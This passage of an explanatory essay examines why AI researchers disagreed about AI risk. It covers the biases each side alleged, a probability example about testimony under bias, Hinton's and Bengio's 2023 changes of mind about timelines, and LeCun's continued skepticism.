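Each side accused the other of having a motive. One accusation was that worried researchers had chosen the field because they already believed in powerful AI, or that they gained from hype. By 2015, Musk had promised $10 million for safety research, and The New Yorker reported that researchers applied for grants rather than mock him. Bostrom's institute helped evaluate the proposals and was itself about to receive $1.5 million from Musk. This funding doesn't explain what Russell or Legg had said before it existed.

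On the other account, skeptics were protecting their field. Russell told GiveWell that colleagues sometimes took claims about risk as an attack on AI. They also had reason to fear inflated expectations. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," LeCun wrote in 2013. Disappointment had often led to cuts in research budgets. Researchers who remembered those cuts might play down both the promise and the danger of AI, but that history also gave them an honest reason to doubt that human-level AI was close.

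A third possible bias is professional vanity. The 2016 respondents gave even odds of automating truck drivers within 10 years, surgeons within 30 and AI researchers within 50. They knew their own job best and may have been right that it was unusually hard to automate, but most people see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than the difficulties of other jobs.

Alexander replied that people who dismiss insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant have ruled out trusting anyone. This does not refute either charge, since both could be true, as a reader named Steve Johnson pointed out. Johnson also asked how anyone could be an expert on intelligence when nobody had defined it. That objection is weaker, because nobody needs a definition of intelligence to check whether a program can solve Putnam problems. Another commenter pointed out that giving everyone else's opinion no weight means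 trusting yourself completely, and most readers have less relevant knowledge than the experts they are rejecting.

Bias makes some statements weaker evidence and others stronger. A hypothetical company researcher has an easier job if the public stays calm. If she privately sees no danger, she reassures the public 90 percent of the time and warns it 10 percent. If she sees danger, she still reassures it 60 percent of the time and warns it 40 percent. Her reassurance is only 1.5 times as likely if she sees no danger (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so it is weak evidence of her view. Her warning is four times as likely if she sees danger (0.4 ÷ 0.1), so it is stronger evidence.

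By the same reasoning, worried people's testimony deserves more weight when it makes their cause seem less urgent. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, for example, expected human-level AI later than AI scientists did, although predicting an earlier date would have helped them raise money.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton was on neither Naam's list nor Alexander's. He had signed the 2015 open letter, which was so mild that signing it showed very little about his views. But later that year, after giving the keynote at a Royal Society conference in London, he talked with Bostrom while a reporter from The New Yorker listened.

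Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and said, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked if he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

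The reporter asked whether people could control such an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biology, but that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and part of him now regretted his life's work. Popular Science, which had assured its readers in 2015 that AI researchers knew better than Gates, reported his departure in *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." His earlier estimate fits what he had told Bostrom, since 2070 was 55 years away in 2015. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google,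 Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he changed his mind because of the previous five years of progress and new language models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4.

Hinton was also still worried about misuse. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* reports his warnings about fake images and text, lost jobs and "bad actors". He denied that he had left Google to criticize it. He told the BBC that he had some good things to say about the company, and that they would be more credible if he didn't work there (reprinted by TechPowerUp, 2023). Leaving also made his warnings more credible, though as a retired scientist of 75 he had less to lose by speaking than most of his colleagues.

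Bengio changed his mind in the same year and for a similar reason. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within two decades and perhaps within a few years. In interviews he suspected that he had not taken the danger seriously sooner because he wanted to feel good about his work, a bias critics had attributed to skeptics. In 2024 he, Hinton, Russell and others published a paper in Science, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", that called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

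LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, but he doesn't share their concern about AI risk. According to Field, he puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. All three have about as much skill at building AI as anyone alive, so skill alone can't explain their disagreement, and a reader can't settle it by picking the best-qualified expert.

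Hinton's case shows that a researcher could be worried in 2015 without saying so publicly, so a count of public warnings would have missed him. He already doubted that people could control a superior intelligence, but he didn't believe it was coming soon and had no hope of doing anything about it. Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained that some people thought the control problem was hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, so neither group saw any reason to make an effort.

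He also gives some support to Russell's remark about privately worried colleagues, but one man's conversation at a reception can't show how many others felt the same. Researchers were poor judges of what their colleagues thought. In 2016 Grace's team asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform workers at every task. More than half guessed "not much", although their forecasts varied enormously.

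Not every change of mind went the same way. Sutton became less worried about AI and more worried about those who wanted to control it. Famous converts also attract more attention than researchers who keep the same opinion for ten years. The typical survey respondent's estimate of the danger did not rise between 2016 and 2023, although respondents expected human-level machines sooner and more of them wanted safety research. Those results are consistent, because an earlier date makes preparation more urgent without making the machines more dangerous once they arrive.
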